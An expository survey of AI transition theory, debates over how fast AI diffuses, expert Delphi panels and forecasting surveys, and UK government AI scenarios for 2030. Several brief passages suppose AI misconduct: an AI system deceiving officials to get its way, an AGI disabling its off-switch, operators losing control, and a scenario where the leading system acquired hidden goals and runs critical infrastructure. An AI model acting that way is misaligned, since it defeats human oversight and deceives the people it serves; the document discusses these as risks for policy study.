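Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, doubt that AI is a general-purpose technology. They grant that it improves quickly and stimulates innovation elsewhere. But the concept describes a single technology, such as the electric motor, that many industries use as a component, and they think AI is too composite to fit. Any AI system combines algorithms, computing power, data and a defined problem to work on. Different industries supply these, under different rules and at different speeds. A few large manufacturers dominate chips, for example, while the markets for data remain opaque.

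They propose treating AI as a *large technical system*, a network of technologies and organisations that depend on one another. The historian Thomas Hughes developed this idea in the 1980s from the growth of electric power networks. He called a part that lags and holds back the rest a "reverse salient", after a section of a military front that has fallen behind.

If AI resembles the electric motor, a government's main job is to help firms learn to use it. If it resembles the power grid, the government also has to consider who owns the network, on what terms others may connect, and what happens when it fails. Vannuccini and Prytkova warn that governments may invest in the wrong things if they consider AI apart from the system around it. A country could train thousands of AI engineers but lack the electricity to run all their programs.

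Part of their case has dated. In 2021 they could describe AI as a set of programs each tied to a single task, such as recognising images, which supported their doubt about its general use. A single language model can now draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. They also saw high set-up costs and concentrated market power pushing AI towards becoming infrastructure, and that point has grown stronger. AI may well be both a general-purpose technology and a large technical system, as electricity was.

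### AI as a regime in its own right

Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that AI is itself becoming a regime in transition theory's sense, one that spans sectors. The framework has four parts, written as F → I → C → P. Finance (F) pays for infrastructure (I) such as chips, data centres and power supply. Infrastructure determines what capability (C) developers can produce, and capability makes productivity (P) possible but does not guarantee it.

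The end of the chain feeds back into its beginning because investors supply money based on the productivity they expect. The chain can therefore run for years on expectations. If actual productivity stays well below what investors expected, the data centres and debts remain without the income to pay for them. Herrera calls such mismatches between parts of the chain *structural misalignment* and regards them as the central risk.

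The same AI capability can have very different effects in two countries. In the framework, this difference comes from four conditions: how well organisations can absorb AI, whether they redesign work around it, how concentrated control over it is, and how quickly institutions adapt. In symbols, P = Φ(F, I, C, G | A, O, H, T), where G is governance and A, O, H and T are the four conditions in that order. Φ means only that P depends on these variables, and nobody has estimated the function.

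Herrera uses Spain and Chile as illustrations and states plainly that the paper does not test anything. Spain has the support of European regulation, public funding and supercomputers, and Chile leads Latin America in regional assessments of AI. Both still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and frontier models. The comparison is useful for judging preparedness because it illustrates that a country can adopt AI widely without controlling it.

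In the framework, productivity may depend on every other element, so almost any result would fit. Sorrell found the same weakness in transition research generally. The framework also leaves out what made the original theory about transitions, namely an older regime for AI to displace and an account of the pathways by which it might do so. Some of the propositions could still be tested. One is that gains in capability bring no proportional gains in productivity unless organisations adapt. A researcher could test this by comparing similar firms that received the same AI tools but only some of which reorganised their work.

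### The case for slow diffusion

The main dispute is about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. First, researchers invent methods, but they tend to crowd around popular ideas. Second, companies turn the methods into products, which must work reliably. Passing a test does not prove that they do. Lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so passing the bar exam does not show that an AI model can do their work. Third, individuals take time to learn a product, and safety concerns slow them further. Fourth, firms change their structure and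 legislatures change the law.

The favourite historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in 1990. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners at first put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts, which gained them little. Factories took decades to give each machine its own small motor, as Newport recounts in *On the Dynamo and Email*, though the change seems obvious in hindsight. The full benefit required a new layout and often a new building, so owners whose existing plants still ran had good reason to wait.

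Steam was similarly slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, as summarised by the IMF (2025), found that the gains came after 1830 because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect.

A prediction about radiology shows the same gap for AI. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Current projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and does not attribute the projected growth to any skill at which radiologists are known to beat AI.

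The newsletter AI as Normal Technology distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day.

For policy, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which is the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sets out their programme, which includes rewards for finding flaws in school and hospital software, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting access to powerful models gains a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up, and leaves society badly exposed once the restriction fails.

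Kapoor and Narayanan separate the risk of misuse from their argument about slow diffusion. A firm has to reorganise before AI makes it more productive, but a criminal can use a capable model without reorganising anything. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and a country could have decades to adapt its labour market but only months to secure its hospitals. Resilience, their preferred policy, also relies on the slow institutions that they expect to delay AI's benefits. It needs many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate, which they concede the American federal government does badly.

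### The case that AI speeds its own adoption

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Hospitals that buy software to predict sepsis are cautious, and each purchase involves meetings, technicians and training. A chatbot needs none of this because it is general and works in ordinary language. A doctor can consult it like a colleague, without asking the hospital.

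The essay cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent. The surveys used different questions, so they do not directly contradict each other. None of them measured how often a doctor changed a treatment as a result, which would matter more.

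The group also argued that AI could transform the world without being adopted by society as a whole. Adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces could be enough. The companies face little regulation and are already skilled users, and the group expected AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years of the essay. It would then become capable enough to tackle the remaining barriers, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

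In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra, who worries about sudden change, points out that the most cautious users determine when AI has replaced the last human job. The first explosive consequence could come from the boldest user. Those who expect gradual change and those who expect sudden change could therefore both be right about the adopters they have in mind.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that greater intelligence will secure permission. Better AI could draft a regulator's paperwork in minutes, but a legislature would still have to be convinced to relax a rule, and voters might object. An AI system could get its way quickly by deceiving officials, but governments would have to treat that as a security emergency. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticize writers who imagine advanced AI dissolving human institutions.

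The opposite inference, that a transition will be slow because it starts slowly, is no safer. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The history of steamships supports this objection, since steam grew slowly for decades before it took over much of the market.

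### What each side would count as evidence

Narayanan has named several developments that would change his mind. One is an AI agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. Another is a system that learns in games or simulations and can then handle open-ended tasks in the real world, because his speed limit depends on AI having to learn much of its work on the job. He would also take it as very strong evidence if AI companies began letting their systems lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums.

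In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys such a system within a decade. Elsewhere they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

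*AI 2027* agrees that AI is a normal technology until about the arrival of strong AGI and that it will spread fairly gradually, so slow adoption today counts for little against its view. Stronger evidence against it would be AI doing nearly all AI research without a sharp acceleration in progress, or the coming decade passing without strong AGI.

Both camps thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and yet, at the end of 2029, still fail at a task as simple as booking a flight, so high test scores would not settle the matter.

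Sarma and colleagues suggest signposts that planners can use without first deciding whether AI progress will be slow or fast. A government that assumes slow progress should revise its plans when AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The share of research that has been automated is hard to observe from outside AI companies.

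### Use and productivity so far

The number of people who use AI does not show how much of their work they do with it. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62 per cent of programmers used AI to help write code, and another in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but neither figure measures the hours they spent using it.

Even wide use of AI can have a small effect on productivity if people use it for few of their working hours. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but according to Narayanan's figures, its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The corresponding estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people were about a quarter more productive in the hours when they used AI. At that rate, they would have to use it in a fifth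 of all working hours to raise productivity by 5 per cent.

The historical research uses an S-shaped logistic curve, on which growth is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. If every adult will eventually use AI, a share of 40 per cent means that adoption in 2024 was close to its maximum speed, which it reaches at 50 per cent. But measured by working hours, adoption was probably still in the long early period when a country can notice a technology and prepare.

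AI's effects on the whole economy are hard to see. Herrera cites research finding that technical progress and heavy investment have not yet clearly produced a sustained rise in aggregate productivity, perhaps because organisations and statistics lag behind the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay repeats the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that economic growth has so far been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But averages can hide losses, and Herrera also cites evidence that employment has fallen among early-career workers in occupations where AI is more likely to replace people than to help them.

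This evidence suggests that the slow view better describes the present, although the estimate of working hours is already old. It does not settle what happens after AI can do nearly all the work of AI researchers, which the two camps disagree about.

Even a large increase in productivity growth from AI may be temporary. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because people kept finding new uses for electric power and the microscope because it helped researchers make further discoveries. A finance ministry that saw a few years of faster growth would need to know which pattern AI was following before it based its pension plans on that growth.

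### Where the theory strains

AI puts pressure on transition theory in four places. Theorists developed their best answers for other technologies, and some apply better than others.

**Many regimes at once.** AI is entering medicine, law, education and defence at the same time, and each has its own regime. Hospitals and courts may follow different pathways with AI, just as factories, homes and tramways adopted electricity in different ways. Treating each sector as a separate case works well for studying a hospital, but it misses what the sectors share, which Herrera's wider regime helps to capture. If courts, clinics and banks all rent the same few models, a sudden price cut could lead them to switch in the same year, and a single fault could stop them all on the same day.

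The scale of AI's effects also makes it harder to move into other work than it was in earlier transitions. Owners of sailing ships who lost their passengers could carry wheat instead. A displaced bookkeeper might move into insurance or customer support, but AI may be shrinking those jobs too. An assessor who studied each sector separately would count the same vacancies several times, as openings for different groups of displaced workers.

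The niches in the historical cases were small, whereas some of the companies developing AI are among the richest in the world. Transition theory partly accounts for this difference, since it allows for transitions led by established organisations. A niche is also defined by its protection from normal market pressures, not by its size. Mail subsidies once protected steamships from having to compete at ordinary freight prices, and investors who accept years of losses now protect AI in a similar way.

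Transition theory can accommodate powerful AI developers, but its standard policy advice needs replacing. Under transition management, governments nurture newcomers, which in AI could mean subsidising the strongest firms in the market. Herrera draws on the political economist Susan Strange, who used "structural power" to mean the ability to shape the conditions under which others act. A company that controls computing power and models can set terms for every hospital that relies on them. Suitable remedies include shared public computing, limits on concentration, and rules that let customers move between cloud providers. The Dutch council also saw a need for such measures, noting that a few firms had come to dominate electricity, cars and computers.

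Unlike steamships, AI can speed up its own development by helping to design better AI systems. *AI as Normal Technology* replies that many limits on progress lie outside the AI system, so improving its design does not remove them. For example, a drug trial must wait for patients to recover or fall ill, however skilled the chemist is.

That answer works better for some barriers than for others. Much of what slows adoption is intellectual work, such as connecting new software to old databases, rewriting manuals and training staff. AI can already do part of this work and will do more as it improves. Other barriers are physical time, money or consent, and AI can reduce those only if people let it. In David's factories, an AI system could have drawn the new floor plan in an afternoon, but the owner would still have had to stop production and pay the builders. An assessor could sort a sector's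 barriers this way. A translation agency has few barriers that require physical time, money or consent, so it may have little time to prepare, while a nuclear power station has many.

Safety testing is a disputed case. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their makers could expand road tests only gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the real limit was how much data the cars needed, which could fall. This is plausible for the learning itself, but a regulator would still need enough miles on the road to know that accidents are rare, however quickly the cars learned.

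Transition management depends on repeated experiments, and a fast AI transition would leave little time for them. If a ministry runs two-year pilots and takes a third year to evaluate each, it completes three rounds in ten years and none in two. The Dutch council's small projects with fast evaluation are the best available answer, because a three-month cycle would allow eight rounds in two years. But some questions take years to answer, such as whether children who start school with an AI tutor will write well at sixteen.

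For such questions, Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible choices is more useful than faster pilots. A school system could keep some classes without AI tutors, and enough teachers to run them, until the first pupils taught by the tutors have grown up. This costs money every year and may look wasteful if the tutors turn out well.

The remaining option is to slow the technology down. As Axios reported in *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions. But the two groups agree in their joint statement that independent auditors should examine the most advanced systems, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments need their own experts to follow what AI companies are doing. These measures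 would let governments find out sooner how much time they have, though they would not slow the technology.

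## Expert panels and surveys

Governments that want to know how long they have to prepare for transformative AI, and what to do in that time, usually ask experts. The answers depend heavily on whom the organisers recruit and how they word the questions, and nobody can yet check the most important answers against what actually happens.

### How horizon scanning and Delphi work

Horizon scanning usually comes early in a foresight project. A team agrees on a subject and a time span, then divides up sources such as journals, patents, conference papers and specialist forums. Each member writes short notes on possible signs of change and why they might matter. The team groups the notes, discards old news and scores the rest for novelty and importance. The result is a list of issues to examine, without dates or probabilities.

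Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi survey in the 1950s to let experts learn from one another without a senior or talkative colleague swaying the group. In the original form, the organisers summarise the answers to each questionnaire and use them to write the next, which can take months. A real-time Delphi replaces the rounds with a single online questionnaire. Participants can return as often as they like until the deadline to read the others' comments and change their own answers. This is quicker, but participants do not all see the same arguments, and someone who answers on the first day and never returns will have read almost none of them.

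### The Millennium Project's study of AGI

The Millennium Project, a think tank with more than 70 groups of futurists around the world, used both methods in a three-phase study of the transition to AGI. It defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as people or better. *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) covers the first phase. After scanning articles, conference proceedings and online sources, the team wrote 22 questions, such as whether future AGIs should have rights and what enforcement powers a UN convention would need. It then collected the views of 55 prominent researchers, executives and other thinkers from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia.

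The Millennium Project (2026) described this phase in a press release as interviews with 55 leading thinkers, but slides for its planning committee put the number of interviews at about 25 (The Millennium Project, 2023). The remaining views came from written replies and public statements. A chief executive's public remarks, even if sincere, are also meant for investors and customers, and no interviewer could ask a follow-up question.

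The second phase was a real-time Delphi on how to govern AGI, open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The organisers recruited through their international network and a web page, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), that invited anyone studying or working on the subject. According to the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. About 39 per cent were from Europe and 3 per cent from Africa. The participants included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a former energy minister, two science-fiction authors and many consultants. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project and was lead author of the final report, also took part. A panel this mixed is better suited to questions about values and institutions than to technical ones, such as whether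 software inside an AGI could audit it continuously.

Participants rated 41 possible requirements on a scale up to 10, and the organisers ranked each one by the share of people who gave it a 9 or 10. This method favours proposals that divide people. A proposal that half the panel rated 10 and the other half rated 0 would score 50 per cent, while one that everyone rated 8 would score zero.

Seventy-five per cent of participants gave top marks to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch, the highest share for any item. Participants generally rated goals higher than the means of reaching them. Sixty-six per cent gave top marks to deterring AGI arms races, but only 28 per cent to learning from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. That was the lowest share for any item, yet the summary recommends the idea to the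 UN without mentioning its score. Sixty per cent gave top marks to respecting Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one participant pointed out that Asimov wrote them as a plot device and repeatedly showed them failing. The scores seem to measure what participants would like more than what they think would work.

The panel also judged how effective five models of global governance would be, with 179 to 190 people rating each.

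| Governance model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, businesses and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 19% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some functions with existing international bodies | 47% | 25% |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
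| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

The panel did not agree on a model. Supervised chip centres and an AGI that nobody owns received almost equal support, although they are close to opposites. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about seven points either way on each figure, so the order of the models means little.

For the third phase, five authors wrote scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035. Di Berardo (2026) summarises their subjects in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* as early international cooperation, decentralised AGI, institutions that evolve to include rights for AI, a UN-led system, and institutional failure, in a scenario titled "Too Little, Too Late".

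Some people took part in several phases. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists Ben Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, and Glenn among the scenario authors. Goertzel's views also appear in the first phase, and the Delphi question about decentralised AGI used SingularityNET as its example. The scenarios therefore develop the study's ideas but are not an independent check on them.

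The real-time format also saved less time than one might expect. The questionnaire closed after less than seven weeks, but the full report came out more than two and a half years later, in August 2026. The delay matters less for views on institutions than it would for estimates of what AI can do.

### How the question changes the answer

The effect of wording is clearest in surveys about dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, was published in a journal in 2025 and reports a survey from 2023. The survey asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would be fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second.

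An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better than humans at every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, which they think full automation requires, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. More likely, "task" makes people think of a single piece of work, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon or a teacher does in a year.

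The framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, a researcher can ask for the year by which an event is 50 per cent likely, or for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Logically, these are two ways of asking for the same belief.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents more recent answers, from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected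 most of the panel to agree by 2050 that such a system exists, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), and the 75 per cent chance by 2065 falls to about 60 per cent (0.8 × 0.75). A rough interpolation puts the 50 per cent point in the late 2050s.

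The older survey's date of 2047 and the newer one's 2050 came from different people answering different questions, so the later date may not mean that experts have become slightly more cautious. The older definition included physical work, while the newer one requires a commercial product and the agreement of most of the panel. The institute also asked the same people the same question twice, nine months apart. The question was how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

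On average, the experts in the 2026 survey gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. In effect, they expect transformative AI well before AGI, so a labour ministry that used the AGI date as its deadline would probably start preparing too late.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next two surveys were about harms and benefits. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. An emergency planner can use this figure without deciding what counts as AGI, but would want separate figures for the two thresholds, because a single bad train crash could meet the death threshold. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covered benefits such as longer lives.

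*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a minister who knew which expert to trust would face a wide range of possible outcomes.

### Why nobody can calibrate a forecast of AGI

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters can check this because they predict rain hundreds of times a year. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasts of its arrival cannot be checked in the same way. If it arrives in 2045, that will be consistent with both a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent forecast for that year or earlier. The forecaster who said 90 per cent will get a better score, but may only have been lucky. A larger panel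 does not solve the problem, because all its members are forecasting the same event.

Past predictions offer a partial test of expert judgement about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. The dates varied widely, and experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier ones that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor, partly because experts judge best with quick feedback, which people predicting human-level AI don't get.

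The median was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2050 in the 2026 survey. Both dates are 24 years after the survey, within the same range. This may be a coincidence, and a survey of thousands of researchers is better evidence than a collection of predictions by people who chose to publish them. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat either date as a deadline.

Researchers can also score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on existential risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both were less accurate on mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July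 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

One such surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 cases. But the 2026 panel was similarly surprised by a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new model. In both cases AI advanced faster than the forecasters expected, which suggests that their longer-range dates may also be too late. However, these are two conspicuous examples, and success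 over months or a few years does not show skill over decades.

### How independent the methods are

Sarma and colleagues accept that the forecast dates are unreliable but argue that changes in them are informative. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would be better than humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is stronger evidence because it is consistent across independent methods.

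Averaging several methods reduces error more when their errors are less correlated. If *n* methods are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent methods. Three methods are therefore as good as 1.5 independent ones when ρ is 0.5, and about 1.15 when it is 0.8.

Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of AGI, but the methods are clearly linked. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's original model relied on METR's task measurements to predict when AI would replace human programmers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about the same measurements. It also worked with METR on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, described in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025).

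Like experts answering a survey, people who use models based on computing power must judge whether past trends will continue. One such model, built by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median date of 2036 for transformative AI when its inputs follow those trends. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares those inputs with forecasts from the 2022 tournament and notes that the trend-based values do not represent the Epoch staff's overall view.

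The shift in dates across the three groups is therefore probably closer to one good piece of evidence than to three. Forecasters are right to respond to a real improvement in AI, but counting that improvement again each time another group revised its dates would overstate the evidence.

Repeated shifts in one direction also suggest that the forecasts need correcting. Forecasters who use their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. If the medians keep moving earlier, the previous ones were probably too late, and a planner could reasonably assume a date somewhat before the current median. The adjustment should be modest, since much of the movement may reflect a single surprise at how capable language models became. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update moved its own dates only slightly earlier.

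### AI tools in foresight work

Foresight teams increasingly use AI in their own scanning and analysis. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum and OECD, 2025) reports that two-thirds of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries were already using AI in their work in mid-2025. Of these users, 69 per cent applied it to analysing trends, 63 per cent to developing scenarios and 60 per cent to horizon scanning. Most used it for simple research tasks, which it sped up by about 10 to 15 per cent. The respondents came from foresight networks, including the organisers' own. The survey recorded their impressions and did not measure whether AI improved the work.

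About 93 per cent of respondents in private firms said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53 per cent in the public sector. Public employees may just be more modest about their skills, but they also reported limits on which documents they could give an AI system.

The most common worry, which 30 per cent raised, was that AI produced unreliable, shallow or unoriginal material. Others feared that its dependence on English-language, Western and historical sources would narrow the results. Some thought AI was poorly suited to foresight because it builds only on existing knowledge, though human experts do too. Newer models probably make fewer errors than those of 2025, but they do not necessarily offer a wider range of ideas. Teams may also be less inclined to question a draft that is fluent and accurate.

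About half of the respondents used off-the-shelf tools, most often Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT, which both relied largely on OpenAI's models at the time. If ten ministries ask the same model for the main uncertainties about AI, they may get ten versions of the same list and take the overlap as confirmation. By the formula for correlated forecasts, ten sources with a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much information as about 1.2 independent ones. A Delphi is especially vulnerable because it depends on experts bringing different knowledge to the group. Participants who draft their answers with the same model may appear to agree before they have read one another's reasons.

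AI can also widen the range of ideas. Some respondents used it to suggest extreme scenarios or find their blind spots. A foresight unit could test which effect is stronger by having two teams scan the same subject, one with AI and one without, and comparing the issues that only one team found. The World Economic Forum and OECD suggest checking results with several AI tools. This should catch some factual errors, but it will help less with missing ideas if the tools were trained on much the same text. Teams can reduce the risk of missing ideas by writing down their own before they consult a model.

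## Scenario studies of AI in 2030 and beyond

Scenario studies help planners test whether a policy would still work after advanced AI arrives, even if they cannot reliably predict when that will be. The British government has produced the most systematic scenarios for AI. It has now produced two sets, and comparing them shows how quickly such work goes out of date. Other groups have described fewer futures in much more detail, and two of these studies each tell a single long story.

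### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as preparation for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts and listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI would improve itself and whether chip supplies would hold. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.

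For each of the five uncertainties, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. On access, for example, a few large firms might control AI through their own services, or many small developers might run it wherever they liked. The outcomes can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways, far too many to write up and discuss.

The office cut the list with *morphological analysis*, a method for finding out which values of several variables can occur together. Analysts compare outcomes two at a time, here in 40 pairs, rather than judging 32 whole worlds. They reject pairs whose outcomes contradict each other, and each rejected pair rules out the eight combinations that contain it. As few as four rejections can leave 13 combinations, the number on the office's shortlist. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

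The method saves a lot of work, but a single wrong judgement can remove a quarter of all the futures. Experts thought very capable AI would most plausibly be tightly controlled by a few firms, because training it would take so much data and computing power. The office treated this view as a tendency because a strict rule would have excluded "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a scenario in which open-source developers release powerful autonomous agents to everyone. The vote introduced a different bias, since a future can be interesting without being one a ministry most needs to prepare for.

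### The five scenarios of 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) keeps the approach and most of the uncertainties. The main change is that it scores job losses separately from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without dismissing anyone. Each of the six uncertainties has a score from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 possible profiles. The scores cover only what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than in mid-2026.

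In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good training data run short. AI writes nearly all software but remains weak at original ideas and open-ended work. A fall in AI share prices holds back growth for a while. Employers give AI little autonomy, and most job losses are among junior staff in fields such as accountancy and customer service.

In *Open Frontier*, AI has the same level of capability but different owners. Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, and so do criminals, who generally stay ahead of defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of an AI system altogether. Most countries outside the United States and Europe depend on Chinese models.

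In *Augmented Growth*, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved. Firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s, and a series of dangerous incidents pushes allied countries to agree on safety standards.

*Transformation Economy* starts from the same AI capability, but employers use it to replace workers. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and weak consumer spending cancels out nearly all the growth AI would otherwise have brought. Two American companies supply the leading systems, so much of the profit leaves Britain.

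*Take-Off* is the most extreme scenario. Automated AI research leads to rapid improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all mental work. The US government and American AI companies form a partnership that controls access to these systems, while China follows closely. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and already runs critical infrastructure.

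| Uncertainty | What a 5 means | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI outperforms experts in nearly all mental abilities | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier | 1 | 2 |
| Security | AI acts as intended and stays under control | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | AI is embedded everywhere and has wide autonomy | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly replaces workers | 4 | 5 |
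| Global cooperation | Countries agree on shared standards | 1 | 1 |

A high score is good on some lines and bad on others, so the total is not meaningful. The scores are also rough. For example, the Slow Burn scenario gets a 3 for distribution in its narrative and a 2 in the annex on changes.

The most useful feature of the set is its two pairs of scenarios with equal AI capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have almost identical AI but differ in who owns it and how employers decide to use it. A department that tracked only the progress of AI models could not tell which of the two it was heading for.

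### Testing a policy, and working backwards

To stress-test a policy, a department asks four questions about it in each scenario. What would make the policy easier or harder to deliver? Would people in 2030 call it a success? Who would gain and who would lose? What should the department start, stop or change now? For example, the Department for Education could ask these questions about a proposal to pay for six-month courses that teach displaced office workers to supervise AI agents.

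| Scenario | What helps or hinders the courses | Who gains | Result by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Few people lose their jobs, and firms need a limited number of staff to integrate and audit AI | Some former junior staff | Modest success, with empty places |
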